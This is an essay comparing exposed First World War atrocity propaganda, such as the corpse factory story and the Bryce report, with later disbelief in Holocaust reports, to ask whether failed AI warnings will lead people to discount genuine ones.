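# Atrocity propaganda and whether false alarms about AI will make later warnings less believed

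## The argument from atrocity propaganda to AI warnings

Atrocity propaganda publicizes an enemy's crimes, whether real, exaggerated or invented, to raise hatred of that enemy and support for a war. The best-known case comes from the First World War, and people usually tell it as a lesson about credibility. Allied governments and newspapers spread false stories of German crimes, the public found out, and a generation later many people did not believe reports of the far worse crimes Germany was then committing. Overstated warnings about artificial intelligence might likewise make people less likely to believe a genuine one.

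German soldiers killed civilians and destroyed towns when they invaded Belgium and France in 1914. Allied propagandists publicized those crimes alongside invented ones, such as cutting off children's hands or, in a 1917 rumour, running a factory that made soap from corpses. In the 1920s, writers including the British politician Arthur Ponsonby and the American political scientist Harold Lasswell showed that propagandists had made up the most horrible of these accusations, according to Steffen Bruendel's encyclopedia article *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda* (1914-1918-online, 2014). When news came out from 1942 that Germany was exterminating the Jews of Europe, many Americans were not ready to believe it, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Here the Nazi Butchers Wasted Nothing* (2017). In *On Disbelieving Atrocities*, the novelist Arthur Koestler (1944) called himself and the others who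 kept trying to spread such news "the screamers".

People warn of two quite different dangers from AI. A misuse warning is that people will use AI to do harm, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. A loss-of-control warning is that AI systems will themselves act against human interests. A toxicologist who worries about a chatbot explaining nerve agents need not have any view on whether machines could escape human control. But audiences rarely distinguish the two, and critics tend to call anyone who sounds alarmed a "doomer", so a failed warning of one kind may well make people less likely to believe the other kind.

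Some of those critics already expect false alarms about AI to make later warnings less believed. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, a 2026 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes people who announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can) was only a few years off. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He objects partly because he wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

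### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument from the First World War to AI runs like this:

1. The exposure of false atrocity stories caused people to disbelieve true reports later.
2. The cause was a general one: a warning that fails lowers belief in the warnings that come after it.
3. AI warnings have failed in the relevant way.
4. Nothing in the AI case offsets the effect.

Therefore audiences will discount genuine AI warnings.

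Discounting here means that earlier warnings lead someone to believe a new warning less, or act on it less, than its evidence justifies. Someone who dismisses a poorly supported warning is not discounting it, and neither is someone who ignores a well-supported one out of laziness or party loyalty.

The first premise was common opinion by the early 1950s. During the Korean War, TIME told its readers that Americans had been sceptical of atrocity stories ever since the tale of the Belgian children's hands was discredited. This partly reflects the second premise too, since a false story about Germans in Belgium was supposedly still shaping what Americans believed about Communists in Korea. TIME praised this scepticism, but the argument treats it as a danger. The magazine's next example was the massacre of Polish prisoners in the Katyn forest, a real Soviet crime that the Nazis reported first,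 so a reader who dismissed every atrocity story from a proven liar would have dismissed a true one.

The exposures of the 1920s may not have caused the disbelief that followed them. Orwell (1943), who had observed atrocity stories at close range, offered another explanation in *Looking Back on the Spanish War*. He wrote that people believe or disbelieve in atrocities "solely on grounds of political predilection", accepting the enemy's and denying their own side's without looking at the evidence. If he was right, the exposures may have done little more than give people a respectable reason for disbelieving what they would have disbelieved anyway.

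The second premise extends the argument beyond the 1940s, and it could be true or false regardless of the first. Even if the exposures did cause the later disbelief, little follows for AI if they did so only because governments had lied on purpose, or because the Nazi crimes were so far outside anyone's experience. If historians instead decide that the exposures hardly mattered, but psychologists find that false alarms reliably reduce trust, the worry about AI remains and the First World War is only an illustration of it.

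The second premise describes what emergency researchers call the false-alarm effect, the measured fall in trust or response after false alarms. Major and Atwood, in *Understanding the influence of the “cry wolf hypothesis” and “false alarm effect”*, note that people use the two phrases in their title interchangeably. A related measure, the false-alarm ratio, is the share of warnings that no event follows. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) report that the ratio for American tornado warnings was 0.76 in 2003, and that the National Weather Service was aiming only to reduce it to 0.70. They call it conventional wisdom that false alarms make the public less willing to respond, but they doubt it.

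People who might give warnings seem to accept the conventional wisdom. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happens. The studies leave open how listeners react. But belief in the second premise could do harm even if the premise is false, because people may keep warnings to themselves.

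The third premise depends mostly on what "the relevant way" means. AI warnings that no disaster followed are easy to find. Whether such a warning failed in a way that should reduce anybody's credibility depends on what the speaker claimed and knew, and on what people did in response.

The fourth premise is a sweeping negative claim, so a single strong offset would refute it. Visible harm from AI might persuade people whom no forecast could. Early alarms might also have lasting benefits. The online essay *Should we cry “wolf”?* suggests that villagers who turn out for an early cry gain practice in responding, while an early cry that nobody answers becomes a precedent to cite when arguing for proper defences against wolves. However, *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes small and unimpressive incidents of AI misbehaviour that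 have left researchers "inoculated against concern". The book itself warns of loss of control, so critics like Marcus are not the only ones who fear that later warnings will be discounted.

Even if all four premises are true, the argument does not establish how much a failed warning lowers belief in the next one. Belief might fall slightly or by half, and only the larger drop would justify much concern about false alarms.

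### Four kinds of warning that come to nothing

Suppose a security firm tells a hospital that criminals are using an AI model to break into hospital networks, and no break-in follows. At least four explanations are possible.

The firm may have made the whole thing up to sell software, which would make its warning a fabrication, a report its author knows to be false. Or it may have caught one clumsy attempt and announced a wave of attacks that would close hospitals across the country within weeks. That would be an exaggeration, a report of something real that overstates its scale, certainty or nearness. An exaggerator can be sincere, since many people overstate things that frighten them. Perhaps the firm's engineers misread harmless traffic and warned in good faith, and no attack came. That would be a false alarm, a sincere warning of a harm that then does not occur. Or the warning may have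 been accurate, and the criminals tried to break in that night but gave up because the hospital had fixed the weakness that afternoon. That would be an averted harm, one that did not occur because people acted on the warning.

A hospital director who knew which of these had happened would draw a different lesson from each. After a fabrication, the director should give little weight to the firm's next warning, however well documented, since the documents may be invented too. After an exaggeration, the director knows that the firm did detect a real attempt, and might reasonably believe its next report of an attempt while discounting its description of how serious it was. After a false alarm, the director would need to ask whether the engineers were careless or made a sensible judgment from what they could see. If the firm averted a real harm, the director should trust it more.

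But the director may not be able to tell an averted harm from a false alarm, because both can involve an urgent message, a bill for overtime and then a quiet night. If the warning works, the harm that would have proved it right never happens. The opposite mistake is also possible, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the prediction saved everybody.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, points out on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that the boy who cried wolf was lying, but people now use the phrase "crying wolf" for anyone who raises an honest alarm about something that turns out fine. The comparison with First World War propaganda can obscure the same difference between lies and honest mistakes, because people remember the exposed stories as lies, while the AI warnings that failed may have been honest. If they were, someone could accept that lies ruin later credibility and still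 reject the conclusion that false alarms about AI will make later warnings less believed, unless there is separate reason to think that honest mistakes do similar damage.

### What a discounted warning looks like

"Nobody listened" can mean that people didn't believe a warning, or that they believed it but ranked it below other concerns, such as prices or the war in the news. It can also mean that they believed it and ranked it high but did nothing, perhaps because acting was expensive or somebody else's job. A Policy Options article about Hawaii's mistaken missile alert attributes whether warnings are "heard, believed and acted upon" largely to the credibility of the source. I doubt that credibility matters equally for belief, priority and action, and each certainly calls for different evidence.

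A poll on whether AI is dangerous measures belief. Many respondents can say yes while voters still rank AI near the bottom of their concerns and legislatures pass no laws on it.

Marcus's complaint fits the middle case. He thinks melodrama about AGI draws attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography. People could then give warnings about misuse lower priority without doubting them. This could happen as easily if the AGI warnings were accurate as if they were mistaken.

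The damage from a false alarm also depends on whether listeners stop trusting one speaker or a whole kind of claim. The villagers in the fable distrust only the boy, and would presumably have believed his mother. Such distrust is often reasonable and does limited damage, since others can carry the same news. Distrusting a whole kind of claim is much worse, because it affects people who have never been wrong. The argument from atrocity propaganda is about this wider distrust, since the people who reported the extermination in 1942 were mostly not the people who had spread the stories of 1917. The counterpart in AI would be a public that dismisses a biologist's first warning about engineered viruses because a software engineer was wrong about the date of AGI.

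AI warnings also have more than one audience. Policymakers have advisers, intelligence briefings and sometimes direct access to the companies, but they also have industries to promote and rivals to beat. Most of the public relies on the news. Either group could discount AI warnings while the other did not. After OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". The journalist Garrison Lovely recounts both statements in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. We can't tell from two officials' statements what the public thought, or even whether past warnings were the real reason the officials were dismissive.

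### Reports and forecasts

An atrocity report claims that something has already happened, such as German soldiers cutting the hands off Belgian children. An investigator who can reach the villages and the witnesses has a fair chance of finding out whether it did. If the story was false, it was already false when newspapers printed it, and nothing anyone did afterwards could change that.

Most AI warnings are forecasts, so nobody can check them until time has passed. Many have no date, so it is unclear when they would count as wrong. Krishnan took a disappointing product as disproof of imminent AGI, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Lovely interviewed, said that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Both can be right, if some warners predicted AGI soon and others said only that it would be dangerous whenever it came. Because so many AI warnings are undated, nobody can calculate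 a false-alarm ratio for them as meteorologists do for tornado warnings, which apply to a stated place and expire at a stated time.

The problem is harder still when a warning states a probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy tells the villagers there is a small chance of a wolf, and they take him to mean that there is one. When no wolf appears, they stop believing him, and on the third day they stay in bed and the wolf eats them. The wolf's arrival was timed to suit the story, but the point about forecasts doesn't depend on the ending. If the boy says 5 percent and is exactly right about the odds, no wolf will come nineteen times in twenty, so one night without a wolf is little evidence against him.

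This can become an excuse, because someone who only ever says "it might happen" can never be proved wrong. Grace, who defends low-probability warnings, concedes on worldspiritsockpuppet that alarmists should not get unlimited deniability. She proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them together. A report of a severed hand doesn't need this method because it can be checked on its own.

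Unlike a report of a past event, a forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. A warning about a cyberattack next month, for example, can lead people to prevent it. Almost everyone who issues an AI warning can therefore claim, honestly or not, that the harm would have happened without the warning. The propagandists of 1917 could not use this defence, because they claimed that the atrocities had already happened.

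Some AI warnings do report past events. If a company announces that criminals used its model to rob a bank last week, outsiders with access to the logs can check whether that happened. Warnings about misuse can take this form once someone has misused a model, but a warning that AI will one day take power from humanity is a prediction. If a company made up such a robbery, its story would be the closest thing in AI to that of the Belgian hands, and an investigator could expose it in much the same way.

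## True and false in the German atrocity stories of 1914 to 1918

### The killings of 1914

The most serious charge against the German army in 1914, that it was killing civilians in large numbers, was true. From August to October, German soldiers executed 5,521 civilians in Belgium and 906 in France, according to historian Alan Kramer's article *Atrocities* (1914-1918-online, 2017). In 129 incidents they killed ten or more people. Kramer's *German War Crimes 1914/1941* rounds the total to about 6,500. He and John Horne set out the evidence in their 2001 book, *German Atrocities, 1914*.

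Most of the dead were men of military age, but a substantial minority were women and children. Soldiers also used civilians as human shields, burned houses on a large scale and deliberately set fire to the university library at Louvain. Many people reported rapes, though historians can't say how common they were, partly because the German records don't mention them.

German soldiers thought civilians were shooting at them, but almost none were. Their training had taught them to expect *francs-tireurs*, civilians who fight without uniform, and to punish them ruthlessly. Infantry weapons now had a range of 1,500 metres, so men under fire often couldn't see who was firing, and they blamed whoever lived nearby. At Dinant, a Belgian town on the Meuse, German troops killed 674 people, a tenth of the population. In one suburb they had rounded up a large group of inhabitants when French soldiers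 opened fire from across the river. A German major ordered his men to kill the prisoners, although the men had been guarding them the whole time and knew they could not have fired. Seventy-seven died, most of them women and children.

Some historians think Horne and Kramer's count is too high. Steffen Bruendel reports in 1914-1918-online that critics fault them for relying on sources from soon after the events, some connected with war propaganda, and for counting people who died during the fighting. These objections could lower the total somewhat, but they cast little doubt on the killings at Dinant, because a German captain described one of the mass executions there, with 137 dead, to the Prussian war ministry's inquiry.

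Allied propagandists also claimed, falsely, that such cruelty was peculiarly German. Russian troops deliberately killed 1,491 civilians in East Prussia in 1914, which Kramer considers comparable in intensity to the German killings, given the smaller population. The Austro-Hungarian army executed at least 11,500 Serbian civilians without trial during the war, and possibly as many as 30,000. Publicity had little to do with the number of dead. Hardly anyone abroad heard of the electrified fence that the German army built between Belgium and the Netherlands, though perhaps 3,000 people died trying to cross it.

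### Rumour and the Bryce Report

Horne, in *German Atrocities 1914*, says that an atrocity story may describe something that happened, something people imagined had happened, or something invented to manipulate opinion. Ponsonby and Lasswell encouraged their readers to put every false story in the last group, but later historians attributed many more of them to imagination. Adrian Gregory, a historian of wartime Britain, argues that most false stories began as rumours and then reached the newspapers, so the public misled the press more often than the reverse.

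In *The German Corpse Factory* (2013), the historian Joachim Neander thinks newspapers and their readers spread such stories in a loop. A reader wrote to a newspaper with something he had heard, the editor printed it, other readers took it more seriously because it was in print, and some of them wrote in with more. On this account, a false story may have no single liar behind it, although editors who kept one going when they could have let it die bear some blame.

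Bruendel traces the tale of the severed hands to the Congo, where Belgian colonial rulers had punished workers and children by cutting off their hands. The scandal was still fresh in 1914, and people seem to have moved the familiar image to Belgium, with the Belgians as the victims.

The real killings also made the false stories easier to believe. Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, thought in 1917 that the Germans had committed so many atrocities that there was no reason to doubt even far-fetched ones. His reasoning had some merit, since an army that has shot hundreds of people in one town is more likely than most to have done other terrible things. But it let him skip checking each new story.

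The most influential collection of evidence had the same weakness. In December 1914 a British committee under Viscount James Bryce, a distinguished scholar and diplomat, began collecting testimony about the invasion. It relied on statements that Belgian refugees in England had made to other people and on translated extracts from the diaries of dead German soldiers. The committee's members questioned no eyewitnesses themselves. Much of the testimony was hearsay, and Neander says the committee used it without properly assessing its sources. Gregory believes Bryce privately knew that much of the detail was unreliable.

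The committee published its report on 12 May 1915, five days after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed 1,198 people. The report sold in Britain for a penny, the price of a newspaper. The government's War Propaganda Bureau distributed it in thirty languages and shipped 41,000 copies to the United States. Charles Masterman, the bureau's head, wrote to Bryce that in America "even the most skeptical declare themselves converted".

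Historians still disagree about how bad the Bryce report was. Bruendel says it affirmed even the most brutal rumours and was probably among Britain's most shameful pieces of propaganda. Kramer says that most of the Allied official reports correctly described the nature and approximate extent of the violence. They disagree largely because Bruendel is judging the rumours and Kramer the overall account of the violence. The report was right that German troops had massacred civilians across Belgium. But it also contained stories of sexual sadism and of cruelty to small children, which American newspapers reprinted at length and Neander calls "ultra-violent and pornographic fantasies". The report as a whole was therefore an exaggeration rather than a fabrication, but people were most likely to remember its least reliable parts.

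The war crimes trials at Leipzig in 1921 did not sort the true stories from the false. The Allies brought no case about severed hands or the bestial murder of women, which suggests that they had no evidence. But they also brought none about the burning of Louvain, which had certainly happened.

### The corpse factory

The story that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers is the best-documented falsehood of the war, and Neander has traced it almost day by day.

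By early 1917 people in several countries were saying that the Germans got their fat from human corpses. The story began with real factories, where German towns had long sent dead animals to be turned into fat, fertilizer and pig feed. Such a factory was called a *Kadaververwertungsanstalt*, a carcass utilization establishment, and *Kadaver* in that word means the body of an animal. The German army set up its own plants in occupied Belgium and kept the public out of them. Meanwhile, the British blockade had made fat scarce in Germany.

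On 24 March 1917 *L'Echo Belge*, a newspaper that Belgian refugees published in Amsterdam, printed a long description of a supposed secret factory in a forest near the German town of Gerolstein. According to the article, trains brought the bodies in bundles of three or four, machines boiled them for hours, and the factory shipped out the refined oil in barrels. A Belgian propaganda office in The Hague was circulating the text. Most Dutch newspapers refused to print it, and some that did advised readers to be very sceptical of it.

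*L'Indépendance Belge*, a refugee newspaper in London, carried the story on 10 April and gave its source as "La Belgique" of Leyden. No newspaper of that name was known in Leyden, and in 2010 Neander and his co-author Randal Marlin still could not explain the reference. In his 2013 book, Neander concludes that the editors most probably meant *La Belgique* of Rotterdam, a real newspaper. If he is right, journalists in London had a real Belgian text in front of them and did not have to invent one, which bears on the question of guilt.

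Also on 10 April, the *Berliner Lokal-Anzeiger* printed a report from the front in which its correspondent Karl Rosner briefly mentioned passing a *Kadaververwertungsanstalt* north of Reims. He wrote that the air smelled as if someone were boiling *Leim* (glue). The plant turned fat into lubricating oil and ground everything else into a powder for pig feed and fertilizer. Rosner did not say which bodies went in, presumably because any German reader would know. Egon Kalkschmidt, another reporter apparently on the same trip, wrote in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* of 12 April that the plant processed horses and slaughterhouse waste.

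*The Times* and the *Daily Mail*, both owned by Lord Northcliffe, published translations of Rosner's lines on 16 April. Rosner's carcass plant became a "Corpse Exploitation Establishment" in *The Times* and a "corpse-converting" institution in the *Daily Mail*. *The Times* also translated *Leim*, the German for glue, as "lime", so the smell became one of burning lime. Older readers would have associated glue with dead horses, but lime made them think of burying the dead, since armies spread quicklime on battlefields.

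It was still unclear from Rosner's few lines whose corpses these were. The next day both newspapers printed them with the Belgian story about Gerolstein and a claim that an unnamed American consul knew of something similar. The three pieces seemed to confirm one another, especially since the Belgian story was detailed and Rosner's lines looked like a German confession. But Rosner and the Belgian story described different places, and only the mistranslation connected them.

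The Reuters news agency sent the combined story around the world that same day, and within two days newspapers in many countries had printed it. Less than three weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that the Germans showed "an almost exaggerated respect for their own dead", but no editor seems to have noticed the contradiction.

The story then gained scientific support when *The Lancet*, the British medical journal, calculated on 21 April that a thousand bodies would yield about two tons of fat, and from that about 200 kilograms of glycerine for explosives. The calculation showed only that the scheme was chemically possible, but the editors of a medical journal in Cape Town, who had doubted the newspaper reports, took it as confirmation and decided they had "no option but to believe it".

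### Who knew it was false

Neander is certain that the translators lied, and calls the translation "a falsification, deliberately made, and with slanderous intent". Frederic William Wile of the *Daily Mail* and J. E. Mackenzie of *The Times* had both worked in Berlin for years, so they knew what *Kadaver* meant in such a word. Staff at both newspapers also regularly read the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, where Kalkschmidt had mentioned the horses.

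Neander has proved that the translation was wrong and that the two men were well placed to know it. It is reasonable to infer that they did know it on 16 April, but this is not proven. German newspapers took up to three days to reach London, and Neander concedes that Kalkschmidt's article may have arrived too late. What followed is harder to excuse. On 23 April *The Times* printed a German denial, called it "definitely and deliberately untrue", and argued at length that *Kadaver* could mean a human body. Neither man corrected the word, though *The Times* did silently change "lime" to "glue" within days. Neander leaves open whether the "lime" mistake was deliberate.

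The government's part is less clear. Badsey (2014), in *Propaganda*, says the Allied governments managed their newspapers mostly by negotiated agreement and seldom used their coercive powers, so the newspapers could have printed the story without an order. But Northcliffe sat on the advisory committee of the Department of Information, which coordinated British propaganda, and the general manager of Reuters ran the department's news division. Neander infers from these links that the department approved the story's worldwide release. Postwar memoirs suggest that Masterman and the department's head, the novelist John Buchan, doubted the story, while a newspaper editor on the committee wanted to use it.

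Politicians later gave conflicting accounts. The Evening Post's *The Corpse Factories* (1925) reported that David Lloyd George, who had been prime minister at the time, said "We knew the story could not be true" and added that the government had therefore never officially issued it. Yet Masterman's bureau had produced and distributed a pamphlet about the corpse factory. The War Office maintained that it had believed the story. If Lloyd George was telling the truth, ministers let the public believe a story they knew to be false.

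Some of the people who passed the story on were fabricating it, and others were honestly mistaken. Whoever described the machinery at Gerolstein made it up, although Neander wonders whether the author meant it as macabre satire, since Gerolstein was also the setting of a well-known comic opera about militarism. The editors in Cape Town were mistaken, as were most of the millions who believed the story.

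### Charteris and the repudiation of 1925

For a long time people credited the story to someone else, Brigadier-General John Charteris, who had been head of intelligence for the British army in France. According to the *New York Times*, he said at a dinner at the National Arts Club in New York on 19 October 1925 that he had started it himself. He said he had swapped the captions on two captured photographs, one of dead soldiers on their way to burial and one of dead horses on their way to a factory, and sent the result to China, where he expected people who revered their ancestors to be especially horrified.

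Back in Britain, Charteris denied having said this. Neander doesn't believe the confession either. Supplying foreign newspapers was not Charteris's job, and nobody has ever seen the photographs. A version of the story appeared in China in early 1917, but the Belgian and British newspapers that launched the famous version in March and April took no notice of it. Charteris may have been boasting after dinner.

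True or not, the speech forced the government to respond, and it did so grudgingly. The exchanges are in Hansard (1925), the official record of parliamentary debates. On 24 November the war secretary, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, said the War Office had believed the story because it had the newspaper articles, a captured German army order about delivering bodies to the plants, and German dictionaries in which *Kadaver* could mean a human corpse. He told the House that the *Lokal-Anzeiger* had been one of the first to report a factory for "dead bodies", so he was still relying on the mistranslation eight years later. When a member asked him to disavow the story, he replied that further questions served no public interest. On 1 December another minister had "nothing to add".

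Britain was then making peace with Germany through the Locarno treaties, and the story had become an embarrassment. On 2 December the foreign secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons that the German chancellor had authorized him to say "there was never any foundation for it". He accepted this denial on behalf of the government and said he hoped that "this false report" would not be revived.

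Neander writes that the government apologized and admitted that Allied propagandists had made up the story. But in Hansard, Chamberlain called the report false without apologizing or saying who had made it up. People still took his statement as a confession. Four days later, a newspaper in Richmond, Virginia, wrote of "frank admissions of wholesale lying on the part of trusted Governments" and predicted that people would long remember them.

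Many people had stopped believing well before 1925. During the war, British soldiers had a saying that you couldn't believe a word you read. The war correspondent Philip Gibbs denounced the corpse factory story as absurd in 1920, and in 1924 an Australian newspaper remarked that anyone who still believed it would be taken for a lunatic. Neander thinks that ordinary war reporting had caused much of the distrust. For four years newspapers had hidden defeats, described battles as thrilling, and promised at least once a fortnight that Germany was nearly finished, and the men who came home knew this was misleading. If he is right, the atrocity stories were only partly responsible for the later distrust of the press.

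Some people never gave the story up. General Campbell, a British officer, insisted in 1925 that he had seen vats for refining bodies in a canal tunnel at St. Quentin. An Australian general whose troops had investigated the place in 1918 said the report was groundless and the supposed factory was a cookhouse. Australian veterans went on arguing about it in the newspapers.

### The exposures and their own mistakes

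Lasswell's *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) and Ponsonby's *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928) correctly say that the corpse factory never existed, but they are probably wrong about where the story came from, because they take Charteris's confession at face value.

Ponsonby made other mistakes of this kind. In one of his best-known examples, a harmless news item about the church bells of Antwerp became an atrocity story as one newspaper after another retold it. Ponsonby took the sequence for real news reports, but in 1941 the American historian James Morgan Read showed that all of it was a German satire on Allied propaganda. Ponsonby also told of an English journalist who confessed to having invented a story about a Belgian baby rescued from the Germans. Neander thinks the confession was almost certainly a parody too, and he could not find it in the archive of the *New York Times*,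 where it had supposedly first appeared.

The stories of the severed hands and the corpse factory are still false despite these errors, but the errors show that exposures can spread in the same way as atrocity stories. Readers in 1928 wanted to hear that the newspapers had lied to them, just as readers in 1915 had wanted to hear that the Germans were monsters, and Ponsonby seldom traced a story to its source. Neander defends him as a pacifist politician who was trying to keep Britain out of another war, not to write a history. That explains why he concentrated on British lies, but it also means that a reader could finish the book without learning much about what the German army had done. One later critic complains that Ponsonby mentioned the fires at Louvain without saying who had started them.

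Some of the doubt about these stories was also propaganda. At the end of 1918 the German Foreign Office set up a War Guilt Department, which suppressed incriminating documents and promoted books at home and abroad that denied or minimized German crimes. Historians have accused it of bribing foreign journalists and scholars. The motive was partly financial, since the Allies used German guilt to justify their demand for reparations. Pöhlmann (2017) says that governments generally steered and paid for interwar research on the first weeks of the war, so a reader in 1930 would have had trouble finding a neutral source on what had happened at Dinant.

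### Disbelief in the killings of 1914

After researchers showed that particular stories were false, many people in Britain and the United States concluded that "German atrocities" in general were a myth. They dismissed the real massacres at Dinant and elsewhere along with the false stories of severed hands.

It is uncertain how many people thought this way. Kramer wrote in 1993 that historians had agreed since 1928 that the atrocities were a product of war hysteria and propaganda. Neander considers this much too strong, because there was no censorship between the wars and no single opinion. He cites the historian Bruce Campbell, who says that ignorance or denial of the German crimes was not the norm in Britain or America. English-language Michelin guides to the battlefields, for instance, blamed the Germans for devastating the region. The exposures were not the only cause of disbelief. People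 were also sick of the war and ashamed of having hated so much, and many Americans suspected that Britain had tricked them into fighting. But even in Neander's more cautious account, the number of people who dismissed the atrocities as inventions grew as researchers exposed more of the lies.

The killings stayed obscure for decades. After 1945 the far larger Nazi crimes overshadowed them. From the late 1950s, according to Pöhlmann, historians whose work served the policy of reconciliation between Belgium and West Germany treated the matter as settled. Horne and Kramer's comprehensive account did not appear until 2001.

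People who draw a lesson from the disbelief of the 1940s seldom mention that some of the true reports that lost credibility were older than the false ones. German soldiers shot their prisoners at Dinant more than two and a half years before anyone in London mistranslated *Kadaver*, and official commissions had already investigated the killings by then. If exaggerated warnings about AI did the same kind of damage, people would doubt the next warning and might also stop believing in cases of misuse that investigators had already documented.

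## Whether the exposed stories caused disbelief in reports of the Holocaust

In March 1916 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that Austrian and Bulgarian forces had killed 700,000 Serbs, some of them with poison gas. On 25 June 1942 the same newspaper reported that the Germans had killed 700,000 Polish Jews, and again mentioned gas. The first report was wildly exaggerated, but the second was broadly true. Walter Laqueur compared the two in *The Terrible Secret* (1980), his history of how news of the Holocaust got out of occupied Europe. He thought some readers in 1942 probably remembered the earlier story, and that people who had once fallen for atrocity propaganda were determined not to fall for it again.

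The first premise of the argument about AI warnings depends on Laqueur being right about this. People must have doubted the news of 1942 because of what they had learned in the 1920s, and it isn't enough that the exposures came before the disbelief. Some people wrote at the time that this was why they doubted the news, and their statements are the best evidence for the premise.

### Editors and officials who remembered 1917

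In *Beyond Belief* (1986), Deborah Lipstadt found that American newspapers from 1933 to 1945 printed a great deal about the Nazi persecution of the Jews, but often on inside pages and with some expression of doubt. She gives the memory of First World War propaganda as one reason. That memory affected editors at home more than correspondents in Germany, who could see the violence for themselves.

The *New York Times* treated the news of June 1942 this way. The figure of 700,000 came from a report smuggled out of Poland by members of the Bund, a Jewish socialist party. The Algemeiner's *How America First Learned of the Holocaust* (2012) says the *Times* put the Bund's story at the end of a column of short items on 27 June. Days later, reporting a press conference by the World Jewish Congress, the *Times* suggested that the death toll included many victims of starvation and maltreatment. On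 4 July an unsigned analysis said the toll could be "from 100,000 to 1,500,000".

An editor might well have handled the story like this because he remembered the corpse factory, but he might also have had other worries. The publisher of the *Times*, Arthur Hays Sulzberger, was Jewish and did not want people to think of it as a Jewish newspaper. Laurel Leff, who wrote a book about the paper's coverage, considers this a major reason it gave the Holocaust so little prominence.

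A rumour about soap gave doubters a more specific objection. In 1942 people in occupied Poland were saying that the Germans made soap from the bodies of murdered Jews, and Jewish officials in Geneva passed on similar reports. On 24 November Stephen Wise, the New York rabbi who led the American Jewish Congress, told reporters in Washington that the State Department had confirmed the killing of about two million Jews. He also said that the Germans were processing bodies into soap, fats and fertilizer. Wise was right about the killing, but historians have found no evidence that Germany manufactured soap from its Jewish victims. An anatomical institute in Danzig did apparently make a small amount from human fat late in the war. Wise seems to have repeated the rumour in good faith, but it sounded very much like the story of 1917.

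In December, *The Christian Century*, an American Protestant weekly, called the soap charge "unpleasantly reminiscent" of the "cadaver factory" lie and questioned whether publishing such charges did any good. The old lie made its editors suspicious of Wise and of the soap charge, but in the same editorial they accepted as probable his main claim, that the Germans were gathering the Jews of Europe in Poland to exterminate them.

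The best-known case is that of Roger Allen, a senior official in the British Foreign Office. In August 1943 the British and American governments were preparing a declaration on German crimes in Poland, and Allen didn't believe the draft's claim that the Germans were systematically killing people in gas chambers. The Jewish Virtual Library quotes him as writing that he could "never understand what the advantage of a gas chamber" would be over a machine gun or starvation. He also complained that the reports were "very general and tended to come from Jewish sources".

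Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, took Allen's side in a minute of 27 August. The gas chamber reports reminded him of the First World War story about making fat from corpses, which he called "a grotesque lie". He wrote that this lie had led people to dismiss true stories of German crimes as propaganda, and that Britain would weaken its case by endorsing stories for which it had no evidence. The British government asked Washington to remove the words about gas chambers, and the declaration appeared without them on 30 August, by which time the Germans had gassed well over a million people.

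Here an exposed falsehood of 1917 helped keep a true statement out of a public document in 1943. But Cavendish-Bentinck believed that the Germans were exterminating Jews and doubted only the reported method. He was discussing whether the Germans had gassed Poles, and he wrote in the same minute that Britain knew they were out to destroy Jews of any age who were not fit for manual labour. The Jewish Virtual Library notes that he had access to decrypted German police and SS messages about the killings.

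He had other reasons for doubt besides the corpse factory story. He thought that the Poles, and the Jews even more, exaggerated German atrocities to stir up the British. He also mentioned that British propagandists had been spreading gas chamber stories as rumours without believing them. An official who knows that his own side is spreading a story for effect has reason to distrust it, regardless of what happened in 1917.

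### The Allied declaration and the polls

The Allies had publicly confirmed the extermination of the Jews eight months before the mention of gas chambers was cut from a later Allied statement. On 17 December 1942, eleven governments and the French National Committee condemned Germany's "bestial policy of cold-blooded extermination". The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, read the declaration to the House of Commons, and the members stood in silence. The *New York Times* reported it on the front page.

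The declaration was itself cautious. It did not mention gas, and the State Department had insisted on removing a phrase that said the reports left no room for doubt. Still, people in Britain reacted as if they believed it. Over Christmas the publisher Victor Gollancz wrote a pamphlet calling for rescue, *Let My People Go*, which sold well over a hundred thousand copies. By the spring the Foreign Office was resisting demands from MPs, bishops and ordinary letter-writers that Britain take in refugees.

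A few weeks after the declaration, Gallup asked Americans, "It is said that two million Jews have been killed in Europe ..." According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Policy During WWII*, 47 percent thought it was true, 29 percent called it a rumour and 24 percent had no opinion. A teaching handout from the State of New Jersey wrongly says that half of the respondents chose "rumor".

Fewer than half of Americans accepted a fact that their own government had just announced. That was a serious failure of belief, but it was far from general disbelief, since believers outnumbered deniers by more than three to two. The question also offered no middle answer, so someone who thought the Germans had murdered several hundred thousand Jews, but doubted the figure of two million, could reasonably have said "rumor".

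By late 1944 few Americans still rejected the reports outright. In November Gallup asked whether people believed "the stories that the Germans have murdered many people in concentration camps", and 76 percent said yes, 12 percent said no and 12 percent had no opinion. George Gallup's newspaper column, *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans are true* (Gallup, 1944), had a second headline, "Public guess on victims too small". More than five million Jews were dead by then. *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* (Greene and Newport, 2018) reports that, of those who answered, 36 percent guessed that the Germans had killed 100,000 people or fewer in the camps, and just under a quarter guessed more than a million.

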